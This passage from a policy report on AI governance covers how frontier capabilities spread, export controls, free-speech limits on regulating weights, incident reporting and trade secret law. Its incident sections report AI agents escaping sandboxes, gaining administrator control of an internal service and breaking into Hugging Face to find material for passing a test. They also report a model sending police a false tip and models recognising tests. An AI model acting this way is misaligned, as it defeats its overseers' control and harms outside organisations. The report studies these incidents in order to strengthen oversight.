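Leaks can also turn limited access into public access. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. A foreign intelligence service would be more likely to keep a stolen model to itself. In that case only one more actor would have the model, but this spread would not appear in any of the lag measurements above.

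### The falling cost of training

Even if nobody published or stole anything, training a model of a given ability would get cheaper, because researchers find methods that need fewer operations and chips perform more operations per dollar. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubles every 8.4 months, so the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.9 to 4.8. He also cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the full cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. Both estimates date from 2024 or earlier.

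A threefold yearly fall in cost is a reasonable middle figure. The training run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour would then cost 139 ÷ 3^t million dollars after *t* years, or about $1.7 million after four. The result depends heavily on how fast the cost falls.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $70 million | $35 million | $8.7 million |
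| Threefold | $46 million | $15 million | $1.7 million |
| Fourfold | $35 million | $8.7 million | $0.5 million |

Outsiders may not get the full benefit of falling costs. Much of the fall comes from better methods, and a company that keeps its methods secret lowers only its own costs. Secrecy makes frontier companies harder to oversee, but it also slows the growth in the number of actors a government must oversee.

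More efficient training also weakens compute thresholds. If the operations needed for a given ability halve every 8.4 months, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in about two years and four months, which is below even the European Union's threshold. Kembery cautions, however, that efficiency gains might run into unknown limits.

### Attempts to control cryptography

Weights and training methods are information, and the United States has tried before to control information that researchers outside government already had. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had little competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical encryption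 system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional society organizing a conference on cryptography to warn that publishing or presenting new work in the field could violate arms export law. Martin Hellman spoke at the conference anyway and, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, presented his students' papers himself. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that it would be unconstitutional to make scientists get an export license before publishing such work. The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the agency's general counsel recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers for review before publication, and some did.

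The US government continued to control software. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition, and it generally let companies export mass-market products only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a researcher in France searched enough of them to break one encrypted session of the Netscape browser in eight days. The American version of the browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

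Strong encryption had spread abroad by then. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book. The export rules exempted printed matter, so readers abroad could scan the code and run it. In January 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls.

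Before the controls collapsed, they left ordinary users outside the United States with weak encryption in mainstream products for several years, although anyone determined could obtain PGP. The controls also left flaws behind. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many modern websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post from a security company, predicts the same failure for controls on AI models. The comparison works well for published weights, which people can copy as easily as they copied PGP, but it is much weaker for unpublished models. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, whereas reproducing a frontier model from a published description requires spending a great deal on compute. Encryption also mostly protects people when it is widely used, while a widely available model that is skilled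 at hacking helps attackers too.

### Code, weights and free speech

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit was one of two that helped to end the encryption controls. Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He argued that the rules left him "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", as Mark and Scher recount. In 1996 a federal court in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. The 1996 decision may persuade other courts but does not bind them.

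Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could freely export a printed chapter containing the code, but not the same code in electronic form. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and it accepted that national security can outweigh an interest in publishing code.

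Both cases concerned text that people write and read. No person writes or can read a trillion weights, so Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled. Even if courts rule that weights are speech, they could still uphold some restrictions on publishing them. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unscrambling DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

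The form of a restriction also affects whether it would survive in court. Mark and Scher think a system for classifying AI research would face the most demanding test, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more tolerant of an agency that approves models before release, provided it follows fair procedures. The Supreme Court set out such procedures in a 1965 film censorship case: the censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because the protections demand little of the government and keep the system from being struck down in its first lawsuit.

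Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. Free speech protections and limits on agencies' legal authority both constrain it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied to climate rules in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's Major Questions Doctrine and AI Regulation* warns that a judge could use the doctrine even to stop the Federal Trade Commission from holding AI companies to their own voluntary promises. Licensing the release of weights under an old statute would be a much larger step than enforcing those promises.

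Other decisions leave more room for regulation. In a 2024 case about social media laws, nearly every justice doubted that using AI tools to curate posts counts as protected speech, according to Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*. In January 2025, the Court upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American platforms, which The Nation (2025) called very good news for AI regulation. Lower courts had blocked President Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020, partly because the emergency powers statute he used exempts informational materials. The government won only after Congress passed a specific law, so a restriction on open weights would probably need one too.

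### Where controls still work

Existing export law mostly does not restrict published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule that required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule did not control open-weight models. A company could therefore have avoided the license requirement by publishing its model's weights, a result that *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

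Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The ways capabilities spread suggest where these are. Chip controls make it harder to train a competing model. Security rules and licenses can protect weights before anyone publishes or steals them. Customer checks can limit distillation, and Dagher argues that existing law lets officials stop sales of training data.

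Export controls can work on unpublished weights, which are not physical goods but sit on a small number of servers whose owners the government knows. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a response to the June 2026 export order against Anthropic, argues too strictly that controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because inspectors can track goods by serial number. Its argument is more convincing for remote access, where a company may have to check millions of users. The legal basis for controlling remote access is also uncertain. Lawfare, a site on national security law, explains that export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to cover this use.

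None of these controls can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. An American ban on the best open-weight models would restrict law-abiding American companies, but attackers elsewhere could still download the models. If American developers were barred from publishing open models, universities, startups and governments that need them would build on Chinese ones, according to an article in Just Security.

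Milder rules remain possible. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has considered staged releases and government approval before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but argues that open-weight developers, like anyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Including open models would avoid disputes over recalling published files, because the review would take place before publication.

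### The NSA's request in 2026

The dispute of the 1970s recurred in late 2026, this time over research done by AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

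Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, objected to slowing the research. In an essay that month, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she supported careful disclosure but argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another country finds the same weakness, a pause would leave the public exposed and without the knowledge needed to replace the broken system.

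The NSA's task is easier than it was in 1977 in one respect, because it needs the cooperation of two companies, which approached the government themselves, rather than of every university mathematician with a relevant idea. Keeping a specific attack secret while engineers replace the vulnerable system is also more defensible than suppressing a whole line of research. Goldwasser's objection grows stronger with time, because other developers will soon have models that can make the same discoveries. If open-weight models trail the leading models by about as much in mathematics as they do in hacking, they could make these discoveries within a year.

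### How much time control of the frontier buys

Control over the leading companies delays access to a capability by roughly four to ten months for anyone who can rent a few servers, about a year for people who want to run a model on their own graphics card, and much longer for those who would have to train a model from scratch. If training costs fall threefold each year, a run that costs $139 million today will cost $10 million after 2.4 years and $1 million after 4.5 years.

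New abilities reach everyone within months rather than years because companies publish their models. If the companies just behind the frontier stopped publishing their most dangerous models, a new ability would still reach several of them within months, but it would take years to reach everyone else, unless someone stole or leaked the weights. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an understanding with Beijing about which models to withhold could delay the spread longer than further restrictions on American companies would.

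Defenders may be able to repair the most important software in a few months, and open models can help them. The Next Web reports that when an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Organizations that slow would benefit from a delay of four to ten months only if their suppliers made the repairs for them.

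## What developers know and governments do not

A delay of a few months helps a government only if officials know which new ability to prepare for. The developer learns this first, and people outside the company often learn nothing until release. The table lists five things a regulator of frontier AI would need to know.

| What a regulator needs to know | Who has the information | What outsiders can learn on their own |
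|---|---|---|
| Which training runs are under way | The developer, and partly the cloud company that rents it chips | Roughly how much computing power the developer has |
| What a model can do | The developer and any testers it admits | A great deal after release, very little before |
| How the developer uses its models internally | The developer | Almost nothing |
| Incidents in which a model did harm or escaped control | The developer, if it checks its logs | The damage, if the victim notices, but often not the cause |
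| How secure the weights and test systems are | The developer and its security contractors | Mostly failures that have already become public |

Governments probably know least about how developers use their models internally. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a company's staff can already be using a model to help build its successor while the public still has the previous generation.

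Companies also publish less than they used to, by one common measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models, including data, computing power and risks. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that each developer became more secretive. The index also doesn't cover what companies tell governments in private.

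### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training and testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computer environments with little or no internet access, but could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI later published a timeline of what went wrong.

On May 12 an agent that needed a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26 agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised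 that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7.

Agents escaped again within two days. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test, and copied four private code repositories. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave matching dates, according to CTech.

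Hugging Face waited a week after the attack to learn who was behind it. The public did not learn about the earlier warnings until August 26, when OpenAI published its account, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. By then, three months had passed since staff first saw agents reach the internet.

OpenAI's own managers also lacked information. The company says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. If a regulator had questioned them on July 6, they could have answered honestly and still left out the most important fact. To learn it, the regulator would have needed to speak to the team that saw the escape in May, or to read the logs.

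The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the results on July 30. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents affecting real organizations. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had apparently gone unnoticed for about three months.

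On October 9 Anthropic reported more unintended actions, this time on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

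Another case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

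Anthropic detected Claude's false tip in late September and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip was submitted. For most of that time, no one at Anthropic knew what had happened. The police, who put the delay at two months, called it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police already had the tip in their records, marked as spam, but learned of the incident only from Anthropic. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behavior.

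In other cases the developer knew but was slow to tell anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

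The UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester, was much faster to disclose what it found. On July 28 it discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organizations, and it published this on August 4. It traced 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends. The institute had less to lose from disclosure than a company would, since the models were not its own products.

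### The evidence METR could not publish

Incidents like these leave traces on other people's computers, but research inside a company can speed up without leaving any. Governments have good reason to want to know how fast that research is moving, because if AI speeds up the development of the next AI, officials have less time to prepare for each new model.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the study's staffing at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models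 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests partly on public evidence. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. METR's conclusion therefore depends heavily on other evidence, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, some intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) particularly regrets the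 loss of the bottleneck analysis, because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration from continuing.

METR's access also revealed that a public statement by Anthropic, though defensible, conveyed more confidence than the company had. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

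METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research in the company's safety commitments. The public learned of this possibility on November 5, nearly four months later. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. If progress has doubled in speed, a four-month delay now hides as much progress as an eight-month delay did before.

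Outside review can also expose weak reasoning. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. Its objections included a staff survey's small sample and its framing. The review lists the survey among the non-public evidence, so readers of the February report alone could not have checked it.

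But Anthropic set the limits of METR's work. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team had declined a job offer there, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

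### Deadlines for reporting incidents

In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, published in *Noema* magazine, the professional AI auditor August (2026) argues that the law should require registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports by a fixed deadline, and independent audits that cover test environments. August expects that no company or country will pause first. These rules would let outsiders observe the race without requiring anyone to slow down.

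August's evidence comes partly from an audit of a university chatbot that answered general questions about the academic calendar. The chatbot had begun opening students' personal records, which it didn't need. Engineers found the problem in the access logs and fixed it, but no rule required them to record it, and outsiders learned of it only because the university chose to hire an auditor. August says most organizations keep no record of such near misses.

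A fixed reporting deadline would have helped most in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have known almost four weeks sooner. A deadline would have helped much less in Philadelphia, because Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the tip. When the deadline starts at discovery, a company can even benefit from not looking, so the rule must also require companies to monitor tests and search the logs.

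The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California already sets deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger, but Fischer and Presta judge that no escape so far has clearly met its definition. In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a broader definition. Hoefer explains that it covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance separately defines near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

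Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had something to report on May 26, more than six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own responders saw the June alert and decided the test could continue, and officials who knew less about the system might have agreed. But the officials could have asked whether the two warnings had the same cause.

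GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also proposes rules on which data developers must preserve, independent investigations of serious cases, and better ways to trace an agent to its operator. The Philadelphia police could have contacted Anthropic in July if the tip had carried a reliable sign of its origin.

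Companies have a reason to keep their reports vague, since a candid report can show plaintiffs and prosecutors what engineers knew and when, as Hoefer notes. GovAI therefore suggests trials of safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and honestly. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A safe harbor should not cover the harm itself, or a company could escape liability for a break-in by reporting it on time.

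Reporting by frontier developers also misses incidents involving models that other people run. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. No developer would have logs of such an attack, so victims and independent researchers would have to report it.

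### Auditors, resident evaluators and whistleblowers

August's proposal to audit test environments fits the events of 2026 better than the proposal to register models before deployment. Registration would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype. An auditor who examined the sandboxes could have found that many shared the same Artifactory credentials and that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages.

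METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tried something close to this during a three-week exercise inside OpenAI. They found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the working system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

A single audit soon goes out of date. OpenAI repaired Artifactory and resumed its tests on July 7, and by July 9 an agent had found a new route to the internet. Resident evaluators, who work inside a company for months or permanently, can check each change as it happens. US bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to being a residency, and Anthropic has also given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the company's cybersecurity incidents. Both sides must agree to any extension. Evaluators with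 a legal right of access would not need the company's consent, though working alongside its staff for years could still make them too sympathetic to the company.

Whistleblower protection helps when employees know about a danger and their managers want to keep it quiet. Companies have used contracts to discourage such disclosures. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened the vested shares of those who refused. It abandoned the practice after press reports. Protection would probably have helped less in the Hugging Face case. Staff saw the signs, but there is little evidence that anyone recognized how serious they were and wanted to warn outsiders.

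### Whether disclosure stops working

All these remedies assume that someone who gets the information can understand it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this assumption fails as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. The paper compares six oversight arrangements, from those for sentencing software in US courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier companies. It rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria, including accountability and the ability to correct the system.

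The sentencing program COMPAS uses a secret formula, and its predictions are only slightly better than those of untrained volunteers. If a court ordered the formula's release, any competent statistician could assess it. Frontier models are harder to assess because they can often recognize a test and change their behavior, so good results may not predict what they will do elsewhere. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this. He rates the voluntary commitments as failing on four of his six criteria.

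Those ratings are weak evidence for the argument, as Rost largely acknowledges. He made them alone, and six cases cannot establish a cause. The most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions, so the commitments may be failing because they are voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute gets a failing grade for correction because it cannot compel a company to do anything. A legislature could give it that power without understanding the models.

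The 2026 incidents count against the strongest version of his claim. OpenAI could reconstruct its agents' actions almost day by day, and some of their messages were in plain English. An inspector did not need to understand how an agent had found a flaw in Artifactory to see that it had reached the internet without permission. The redactions at Anthropic are an even more direct test, because Rost says his theory would be threatened if someone found a highly capable system that was opaque for proprietary reasons, which disclosure can fix. Much of what readers cannot check in METR's assessment is hidden for proprietary reasons.

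His argument is stronger when it concerns what a model might do in future. METR saw the redacted evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Disclosure would let more experts examine it, but they might disagree too. People also cannot closely read 141,006 test runs, so auditors will need AI to search them. This is a practical example of Heidelberg's point that controlling AI requires AI. A regulator can check such a tool by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many the tool finds. This works less well if the models under investigation learn to recognize what the tool looks for.

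Disclosure is still useful for frontier models, but it is much better evidence of past behavior than of hidden abilities. Governments should therefore give more weight to records of what models did than to tests of what they might do.

### Secrecy that helps control

Disclosure also has a drawback for regulators, since secret methods spread more slowly. Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons can be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced a particular redaction.

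Most of the information a regulator needs would be of little use to a rival. Knowing the date of an escape or the size of a training run would not help a rival build a better model. Descriptions of security flaws are more sensitive, but only until the flaws are fixed. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about one flaw on July 6, seven weeks before it published its full account. Evidence about the speed of research is the hardest to share, because competitors could also use figures on which methods are improving fastest to decide where to invest.

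A government could read such evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Officials could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence, and an independent reviewer could decide which redactions were necessary. Any agency that collected the secrets of several developers would be an attractive target for spies. It should therefore collect findings and incident records routinely, but inspect weights and detailed methods only on each developer's premises. The public would still have to trust the officials, which is harder while the Trump administration refuses to release information about its own framework for testing models.

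## Trade secret law as a barrier to oversight

A developer that doesn't want to hand over its records can call them trade secrets. But under US law, developers can use their intellectual property rights against competitors and mostly not against a government. Those rights therefore give little support to the commentators Baker describes, who count intellectual property among the reasons governments cannot govern AI.

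### What counts as a trade secret

Patenting an invention means disclosing it. The application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the US patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. Copyright covers expression, such as the text of a program, but not the ideas or methods behind it. It may not cover model weights, because a computation produces them and US copyright requires a human author. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys say this shortage of other protection is one reason AI companies now rely on trade secret lawsuits.

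Federal and California law use nearly the same test for a trade secret. The information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret needs no registration and has no fixed term, but protection ends once the information becomes generally known. Protection also doesn't extend to a rival's independent discovery of the same information.

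Unpublished weights, training data and training methods can pass this test, but weights a company has published cannot. Much of what a regulator wants to know, such as the date of an agent's escape, is of little use to rivals, so it probably fails the test even if the company marks it confidential.

A valid trade secret also gives a company no general defense against the state. The federal trade secrets statute does not prohibit lawful government activity, and it protects employees who reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Courts also order companies to produce secrets. When authors sued OpenAI over copyright, their lawyers could inspect its training data on a secured computer with no internet connection.

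### The public, regulators and rivals

The effect of disclosing a trade secret depends on who receives it. Publishing the secret destroys it, but giving it to a regulator in confidence leaves the owner's rights intact, provided officials keep it secret. If a rival gets the information, it can lose most of its value to the owner, even if the public never learns it.

Rivals can learn an AI company's secrets without going through regulators. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so engineers carry what they know from one AI company to another. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026),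 she held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The leading case on government demands for trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court decision about pesticides. A manufacturer must register a pesticide with the federal government before selling it, and submit its formula and test data on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto objected when Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish some of this data and use it to assess other companies' applications.

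The Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets are property. The Fifth Amendment therefore applies, and the government may not take them for public use without just compensation. But whether a disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, summarized the result in a 2025 opinion that PhRMA's *Appendix* (2026) reprints:

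- Before 1972 the statute did not mention disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and worked in a heavily regulated industry, so disclosing this data was not a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978 companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the EPA from disclosing it. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- From 1978 the statute allowed the EPA to publish health, safety and environmental data even if it was secret, though manufacturing processes stayed protected. Monsanto knew these terms and submitted its data anyway in order to sell its products, so disclosure was not a taking.

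The Court also refused to block disclosures in advance. A company that had lost property could sue the government for money afterwards.

A legislature can therefore require AI developers to submit trade secrets if it states the terms beforehand and they serve a legitimate purpose. It can also provide for some publication. But if the government promises secrecy and later breaks that promise, it might owe compensation for methods worth billions of dollars.

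The precedent is less secure for AI because AI doesn't have a long history of regulation, as pesticides do. A company could more plausibly claim that it expected secrecy even where the law was silent. Even for pesticides, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor doubted that a history of regulation ruled out such an expectation. In her separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case, she pointed out that the industry was just as heavily regulated after 1972, when the majority thought Monsanto could expect secrecy.

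The other difficulty is whether permission to sell AI is a benefit that a government can exchange for trade secrets. In 2015 the Supreme Court considered a program that made raisin growers give part of their crop to the government. Officials argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins, much as Monsanto had accepted the terms of pesticide registration. The Court disagreed: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that can break into secure computer systems is more like a pesticide than a raisin, but an ordinary chatbot may not be. A disclosure rule limited to frontier models would therefore be easier to defend than one that covers every AI product.

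### xAI's suit over training data

California's AB 2013 is one of these broader rules. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including where the datasets came from, how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers models released as far back as 2022, but exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defense.

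xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 and posted a short summary the next day. It set out its case in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to suspend enforcement while the lawsuit continued. The company argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Consumers would gain little from the details, in its view, but rivals could use them to fill gaps in their own training data.

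xAI argues that forced publication is automatically a taking because it ends the owner's right to exclude others, which is the essence of a trade secret. The company said it would also win under the more flexible test that courts use for regulations, which weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic harm and the character of the government's action. xAI began investing in early 2023, about a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, which gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

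Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, and never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI may be able to fix this later by giving the court specific evidence under seal.

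Even with better evidence, xAI would face an unfavorable precedent. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 opinion concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on large price increases. A state agency publishes the reports and can include trade secrets if the public interest requires it. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, argued that any such publication without compensation would be a taking. The court declined to treat disclosure as an automatic taking, applied the flexible test and ruled for Oregon.

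Oregon's law differs from AB 2013 in ways that help xAI. Oregon lets companies claim trade secrets in their reports, its trade secret law has had a public-interest exception since 1987, and the federal government has regulated drug makers since 1906. PhRMA also had to show that every possible use of the exception would be unconstitutional, whereas xAI needs to show only that AB 2013 takes its own property.

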